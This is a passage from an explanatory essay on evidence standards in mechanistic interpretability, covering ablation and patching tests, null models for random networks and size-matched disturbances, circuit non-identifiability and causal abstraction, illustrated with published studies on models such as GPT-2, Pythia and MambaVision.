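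Hub neurons are harder to classify. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treated each number in a layer's hidden state as a neuron and calculated how strongly each pair of neurons in the layer is correlated as a model reads a text. Hubs are the neurons with the strongest correlations overall. Setting the top 1% of hubs in the middle layer to zero lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 45.4% in the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models and 69.8% in the largest. Removing random neurons lowered it by less than 1%.

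Larger models may show larger drops because they start with higher accuracy, not because they rely more on their hubs. If the percentages are shares of the original accuracy and every model ends up guessing among four options, a model that starts at 46% loses about 45%, and one that starts at 83% loses about 70%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models actively use their hubs, but zero ablation would have given the same result if the hubs only held a constant value. Nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs were hubs on every text they tried, which would fit an enabling condition. Some hubs may even be massive activations. Dimensions that all spike at the first token will be strongly correlated on any text, because one extreme point can dominate a correlation. Replacing the hubs with their means would test this guess.

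The same paper has better evidence for a different neuron. Zheng and colleagues set single neurons in Qwen2.5-0.5B to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in turn. Changing one neuron in layer 12 altered 3.57 times as many answers on science and engineering questions as on social science questions. This difference suggests some specialisation, but it doesn't show what the neuron contributes to a science answer.

### Role functions

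In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is whatever it does that helps explain a capacity of the whole system. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how blood delivers oxygen. Philosophers call these role functions, to distinguish them from functions that depend on why a part evolved.

On this account, the Name Mover heads have the function of copying the name they attend to, because that copying is part of the explanation of how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John prompts. But massive activations also have a function, supplying a constant, and a bottleneck has the function of passing a signal on. Role functions therefore don't separate these cases by themselves, but assigning one requires a researcher to name the capacity it contributes to, and "important for the task" doesn't name a capacity.

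Critics object that the criteria for role functions are too permissive. The heart's noise helps explain the body's capacity to make thumping sounds, so making noise would count as one of the heart's functions. By the same logic, any component with a high score has a function relative to some description of the output.

Cummins replies that some analyses are worth more than others. A good one explains a sophisticated capacity by simpler capacities of a different kind and the way they are organised. "The body thumps because the heart thumps" meets none of these conditions, and neither does "the network gives the right name because this head gives the right name". Wang and colleagues' analysis of 26 heads does much better, because detecting a repeated word, discouraging attention to it and copying a name are all simpler than the task, and none of them would solve it alone.

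An analysis can meet Cummins's standard and still describe a mechanism the network doesn't use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that only reproduces the network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match its internal activity, layer by layer. Assigning a role function requires the second kind. More than one analysis can still be right. Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that no single level of description is the true one. A head might copy names in one good explanation and be a small part of a larger copying unit in another.

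### Mutual manipulability

Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) addresses the related problem of how to tell a mechanism's components from its background conditions. Consider a task in which people complete the beginnings of words, such as turning "gar" into "garden". Stopping someone's heart would prevent them from doing this, but nobody thinks the heart is part of the mechanism for completing words.

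Under Craver's criterion of mutual manipulability, a part is a component of the mechanism for a behavior if changing the part changes the behavior and changing the behavior changes the part. For example, stimulating the relevant brain region affects how people complete words, and completing words makes that region more active. The heart meets only the first half of the criterion, at least roughly. Craver adds that intervening on a background condition has very unspecific effects, since stopping the heart prevents every other behavior too.

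Ablation and patching test the first half. To test the second, a researcher can change the task or its details and record whether the component's activity changes. Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B easily pass the first half but nearly fail the second, because their values barely change from text to text. The Name Movers pass both, since they write different names on different prompts.

Baumgartner and Gebharter objected in 2016 that a behavior consists of what the parts do, so nobody can change the behavior without changing the parts at the same time. The second half of the criterion therefore can't use an intervention in the strict sense, which has to act on one thing at a time.

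Craver, Glennan and Povich replied in 2021 that such experiments really intervene on the input, since the experimenter gives people a task and then observes the brain. On this reading, a component is anything that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. The reply works well for neural networks, where changing the prompt is a clean intervention. Mutual manipulability is then a good way to exclude enabling conditions, but it counts every bottleneck as a component, including the residual stream, which lies squarely between input and output.

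### Tests that separate the cases

No single measurement separates a functional component from both a bottleneck and an enabling condition. Several together can, because the three should behave differently:

| Test | Bottleneck | Enabling condition | Functional component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to many of its normal states | The output follows the donor prompt in every respect | The output hardly changes | The output changes in one particular respect |
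| Remove it and try unrelated tasks | They all suffer | They all suffer | Only tasks that need its job suffer |
| Look for another component with the opposite pattern of damage | None | None | There may be one |
| Replace it with something trivial | A copy of its input will do | A constant will do | Neither will do |
| Compare what it reads with what it writes | The same information in the same form | Nearly the same output for any input | The output selects from the input or transforms it |

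The first test needs varied donor prompts. If they differ from the clean prompt only in their names, patching a bottleneck changes only the name, so the bottleneck looks like a component that handles names. A donor prompt on an unrelated subject would reveal the bottleneck, because the model would then give that prompt's answer. For enabling conditions, mean ablation is a quick version of the same test, though an average over prompts can hide a few on which the component's state matters.

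The second test fits a common intuition about background conditions. Bourrat points out that the oxygen around a match permits many events besides the lighting of the match. But the readout can make damage look more selective than it is. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, perplexity rose by a factor of 4,400, while accuracy on the science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can no longer write a sentence may still be able to choose the most likely of four given answers. Someone who measured one task by perplexity and another by multiple choice might therefore conclude that the super weights matter only for the first.

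Even with the same readout, removing a component may impair one task more just because that task is harder. Neuropsychologists deal with this by looking for a double dissociation. If damage to one region impairs speech but not face recognition, and damage to another does the reverse, difficulty alone can't explain both results. The test also rules out enabling conditions, because removing one would impair both tasks. Khemais came close to a double dissociation with the network that looks up disguised and undisguised keys. Removing a head impaired one kind of lookup, and removing the same head together with an MLP impaired the other. The dissociation isn't clean, because the second removal includes the first.

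A double dissociation doesn't prove that each task has its own module. David Plaut (1995) damaged an artificial network that read words, and some damage mainly affected concrete words while other damage mainly affected abstract ones. The network had no separate part for either. A double dissociation supports the claim that two components contribute differently, but a claim about what each one does needs further evidence.

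Csordás and colleagues ran a version of the fourth test on whole layers by skipping one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, so that the layer's input passed through unchanged. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network affected predictions for later tokens much less than skipping one in the first half, although it still affected the prediction for the current token. Patching the whole residual stream at any of these depths would have given a perfect score. Skipping a layer measures that layer's own contribution much better, because it removes what the layer computes while still letting information from earlier layers through.

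Replacing a component with a fitted linear map is a weaker test than replacing it with a copy of its input. If the linear map fails, the component does something nonlinear, but if it succeeds, the component might still do a specific job, since a linear map can rotate information into a form that later layers can use. With its attention weights fixed, an attention head's output is a linear function of the vectors it attends to, but much of the interesting computation in a Name Mover head is in determining those weights.

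The last test should check whether a simple readout, such as the logits, can use the information after the component acts but couldn't before. The amount of information alone isn't enough, because no component can add information about the prompt to what it reads. By that measure, a head that selects the right name from two would look worse than a component that passed both on unchanged.

### A Name Mover and an enabling condition

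The evidence from these tests is incomplete even for two well-known cases, the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small and the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed so far ran the test.

| Test | Name Mover heads | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Many normal states | Partly reported: over many names, the heads would write the name they attend to more than 95% of the time. Untested: which name the model outputs for each state | Reported: replacing them with their means leaves perplexity and accuracy unchanged |
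| Unrelated tasks | Untested | Reported: setting them to zero ruins predictions on three kinds of text and accuracy on five benchmarks |
| Double dissociation | Untested | Untested, but unlikely, since no task seems to survive |
| Trivial replacement | Partly reported: a constant loses much of the heads' direct contribution. Untested: a plain copy of the input | Reported: a constant works |
| Reading and writing | Reported: they read two names and a signal about which to avoid, and write mainly the other name | Reported: very different tokens give nearly the same vector after normalisation |

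The massive activations behave like an enabling condition in every test so far. Comparing what the Name Movers read with what they write gives strong evidence that they have a specific function. It also counts against their being a mere relay, because two names go in and mostly one comes out. How to describe that function is less clear without results on unrelated tasks. The heads might copy only names, or they might copy any word that other heads direct their attention to, which would make "Name Mover" too narrow a label.

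Attention sinks would be a more informative test than either. If they work as gates, fixing a head's attention to the first token at its average should hurt the model's performance, because the head could no longer adjust its contribution to suit the text. If they are only another constant, the average should work as well as the actual values, as it does for the massive activations that create the sinks. Results from the retrained models suggest that performance would drop, but the experiment has yet to be done on an ordinary trained model. It would also need a baseline, because fixing any head's attention at its average may hurt performance somewhat.

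## Null models, random networks and non-unique explanations

Overwriting almost any component does some damage, so a researcher needs a null model, which gives the score to expect when there is nothing to find. A 2009 neuroscience study shows what can happen without one. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

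### Random networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same weakness. They gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A network with random weights has learned nothing about sentiment, but it still turns different sentences into different activations, so a probe can detect differences in wording.

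Their survey of earlier work includes similar results for other methods. Heatmaps that mark the pixels behind an image classifier's decision can still look plausible when the classifier's weights are randomised, and tools for learning features have found apparently meaningful ones in transformers with random weights.

They propose a simple test:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well the resulting explanation fits.
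2. Randomise the network B times and apply the same method to each random version.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of random versions that fit at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one on the chosen measure of fit. That measure could be a probe's accuracy, how well a circuit preserves the network's behavior, or how well attribution scores correlate with the effects of real interventions.

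So far they have reported the test only for probes, with 20 random networks each time. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than chance, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. In Pythia-160M, a probe for the locations of places clearly outperformed the random versions by the final layers.

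With 20 random networks, p can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a layer therefore fails if even one random network matches it. No layer could pass a standard correction for testing 12 layers, the kind of correction missing from the salmon analysis, because that would take at least 239 random networks.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call this control a very low bar, and it is even lower for causal scores. A network with random weights can't do the Mary-and-John task, so it has no performance to lose when one of its heads is ablated. Nearly any component of a trained network would score higher. A more useful null model keeps the trained network and randomises whatever is being scored.

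*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a proposed circuit with random sets of attention heads in a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. The circuit has six of the network's 16 heads and an AUC of 0.953, where guessing would give 0.5. But 200 random sets of six heads had an average AUC of 0.869, and eight of them did at least as well as the circuit. If that share holds for all 8,008 possible sets, about 320 would do at least as well. The circuit is better than most sets of six heads, but much of its score doesn't depend on which six are kept.

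In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves a behavior, whether the behavior is localized in the circuit, and whether the circuit has superfluous parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Those built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

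### Disturbances of the same size

An ablation can also do damage just because it disturbs a sensitive part of the network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) measures how much of an ablation score this explains. MambaVision is an image classifier whose smallest version has 12 blocks that move information between parts of the image. Six use attention, and the other six use Mamba, which processes the image piece by piece and keeps a running summary.

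Mean ablation of a block adds a vector to the residual stream equal to the block's average output minus its actual output. If a block outputs (3, 1, 0) and its average is (1, 1, 1), ablation adds (−2, 0, 1). A size-matched null adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, such as (1, −2, 0). The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it is unrelated to what the block computed. Kousar and Zia define the content effect as the damage from ablation minus the damage from adding shuffled vectors.

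They ran both on 50,000 images, with ten different shuffles for each block. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for five of the 12 blocks.

| Block | Type | Rank by ablation | Ablation | Shuffled disturbance | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2B4 | Attention | 1 | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| L2B5 | Attention | 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| L2B0 | Mamba | 6 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
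| L3B3 | Attention | 8 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| L2B1 | Mamba | 12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.02 |

The shuffled disturbances rank the 12 blocks in a similar order to ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.83. So the ablation ranking is poor evidence about what the blocks compute. Ranking the blocks by content effect moves L2B4 from first to last and L3B3 from eighth to first. L3B3 is the only block whose content effect remains significant after a correction for 12 tests, so the rest of the new order may be mostly noise.

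The ablation scores mainly measured how fragile the network is at each position. Disturbances of about the same size relative to the residual stream caused drops of 0.58 points at L2B5 and 0.08 at L2B1. Kousar and Zia can't tell whether attention blocks are more fragile themselves or are just in more fragile positions, because the Mamba blocks always come first within a stage.

A null that always agreed with ablation would be useless, so they also tested two image classifiers that use only attention. They found significant content effects in seven of 12 layers of DeiT-Small and eight of 12 blocks of Swin-T. Ablation also does more damage in those models, which leaves more room for an effect. The typical content effect was 91% of the damage in DeiT-Small, 24% in Swin-T and 20% in the small MambaVision, so MambaVision's ratio isn't unusual.

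The null can produce artifacts. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling reduced performance by 10.1 points and ablation by only 1.4. Shuffling is known to carry the risk of putting large numbers where the network normally has small ones, so Kousar and Zia repeated the comparison with a null that keeps every magnitude in place and flips some of the signs. In MambaVision, this gave much the same result.

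L2B4 may still compute something useful. The shuffled disturbance adds noise to the block's output, while ablation removes it, so the two can do equal harm for different reasons. Removing all six attention blocks at once caused a drop of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects, while shuffled disturbances in all six caused a drop of at most 7.8. The blocks' computations clearly matter, but ablating one block at a time can't show this.

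### Several explanations can pass the same test

A score can beat a good null model and still fit more than one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence could, in principle, single out its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in interpretability can single out an explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

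Researchers found 85 circuits that compute exclusive-or perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fit the network, with 159 possible matches in total, and each match predicted the result of every swap of neuron activations between inputs.

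One neuron can have two interpretations. If it adds two binary inputs, its activity is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if any activity above 0 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Each interpretation must also fit the neurons that come later, but many combinations of interpretations do.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the largest circuits. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

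Some of this variety arises because the network has redundant pathways, and is no reason for doubt. If two pathways can each perform the task, a circuit containing either or both will pass the test, and the correct description includes both. Running a circuit alone only tests whether it is sufficient, but further interventions could reveal the second pathway. Redundancy doesn't account for the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit, which disagree about what the same neurons compute.

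These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but there are signs of the same problem there. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC, an automated method that removes connections one by one, found substantially different circuits when the only change was the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. A gradient-based method was sensitive to which names appeared in the Mary-and-John prompts.

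Two circuits that agree on the tested prompts may disagree on others, and then someone who relies on the wrong one will mispredict the model's behavior. This is a problem for the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation is useful. Physicists can use whichever of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics is convenient because the two agree on every prediction.

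Another reply is to test whether two models share an interpretation without identifying it, as Sun and Toneva (2026) do in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they don't, the two models probably work the same way. On a task with six known algorithms, the method gave high agreement for models with the same algorithm and low for the rest. On Mary-and-John prompts, average agreement was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. To make the variants of these language models, Sun and Toneva had to rely on published circuits to decide which parts don't affect the task, so the method doesn't fully avoid the problem.

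### Mappings that fit any network

This problem gets worse if researchers use causal abstraction, which swaps activations between pairs of prompts, and allow a complicated mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this mapping can take any form, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task.

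The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that some state of each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, the mapping can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the two prompts from the activations, runs the algorithm itself to get the answer after the swap, and picks a state that makes the network give that answer.

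The experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tried to align Pythia models with a simple algorithm for the Mary-and-John task. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. They reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights when they used a flexible neural network as the mapping. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model starts to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of training.

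The most popular remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the Pythia experiments, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as it should in a good test. There is also reason to expect linear mappings to be relevant because, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes, later parts of a system can probably read information easily if it is available in linear form. When that paper appeared, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks.

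A linear mapping can mislead too. In the Pythia experiments it sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so it may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear mappings link causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The strictest mappings, which only rotate the activations, failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility, so researchers can't avoid the problem just by choosing the simplest mapping.

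Testing on new inputs is the better reply, but the names in them must be new too. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on random networks using prompts kept out of training, but the mapping failed when none of the test names had appeared in training. A mapping that represents the order of the names, unlike a lookup table, should also work for unfamiliar names.

### Calls to state assumptions

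Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers should be more explicit about what their evidence can show. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state the identification assumptions behind every causal claim, meaning the conditions under which the evidence would single out the claimed mechanism. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the proposed components include all the relevant causal pathways, patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the readout captures the behavior of interest.

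Researchers checked whether ten well-known papers stated the assumptions their causal claims needed. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four didn't state any. Five papers treated a measure like faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three more did so in part. The two that did not were about how such measures can fail.

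Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections, but they were almost certain to find none because they read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. The coders agreed only moderately, and the number of papers that substituted a measure for an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. The ten papers weren't a random sample either. The audits make it plausible that the habit is common but can't show how common.

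Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on the count. They ask researchers to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how the evidence identifies the cause. The main text would then list the assumptions, with a way to test or challenge each one and an explanation of what would change if the assumption failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this could become boilerplate.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, focus on the strength of the claims. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence for one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher level. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

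| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Refusal can be read off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
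| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

They coded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That share depends largely on how one interprets the verbs in the claims. For instance, they counted "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim, though many authors may mean something weaker.

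Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. So a pragmatic researcher still has to ask which explanation is right, at least when performance on new inputs matters.

### Does a known network need fewer assumptions?

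A good objection to borrowing these standards from other sciences is that a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without a change, and read every value it computes. A doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo under identical conditions, so a drug trial has to compare different people and assume the groups are alike. For networks, most of the assumptions that economists worry about, such as the absence of hidden common causes, hold automatically.

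The objection is right about the score. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues accept that the effect of a specified intervention in a specified network is identifiable. Because it is, Pearl's top level is also easier to reach than Joshi and colleagues suggest when they call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. One more run can show whether zeroing a certain head would have changed the answer on a certain prompt. It is much harder to find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised a request as dangerous, because nobody knows which change to the activations would produce that recognition.

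The objection fails for claims about mechanisms. Tens of thousands of explanations fit the exclusive-or network even with complete access to it, and a flexible mapping could match an algorithm to a random Pythia model even with full knowledge of the model. Interpretability researchers can skip most of the assumptions about hidden causes, but they still need to explain why their result supports one mechanism over others that would give the same score.

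### What to report with a score

Researchers should report a score alongside the result from a suitable null model, ideally one that repeats their whole procedure. If they chose a circuit as the best of a thousand candidates, they should compare it with the best of a thousand random ones.

It also needs an uncertainty estimate that covers the random choices in the null as well as the choice of inputs. The first block of Swin-T seemed to have a content effect of 1.65 points with a single shuffle, but the estimate fell to 0.32 with ten. Ordinary error bars can also mislead when researchers scan many components and refine their hypothesis as they go. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers estimates that stay valid in that situation.

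The final test should use inputs that differ from those used in the search in whatever respect the claim covers. Kousar and Zia found a significant content effect in one MambaVision block on clean images, but in four blocks when they added random noise. With noise, some early Mamba blocks lost up to 4.1 points more than their nulls, which a claim about clean photographs wouldn't have predicted.

Finally, the claim should specify the intervention, the readout and the inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a small set of components that preserves much of a model's performance under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure.

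Someone reporting a well-controlled result for block L3B3 would say that replacing the block's output with its average lowers the smallest MambaVision model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs by 0.23 points. That drop is 0.19 points larger than the one from shuffled disturbances of the same size (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29). They would add that the shuffled disturbances do more harm than the replacement when the readout is the log-probability of the right answer, and that the result comes from a single trained model. This is decent evidence that the content of the block's output affects which answer the model ranks first, but it doesn't show what that content is.
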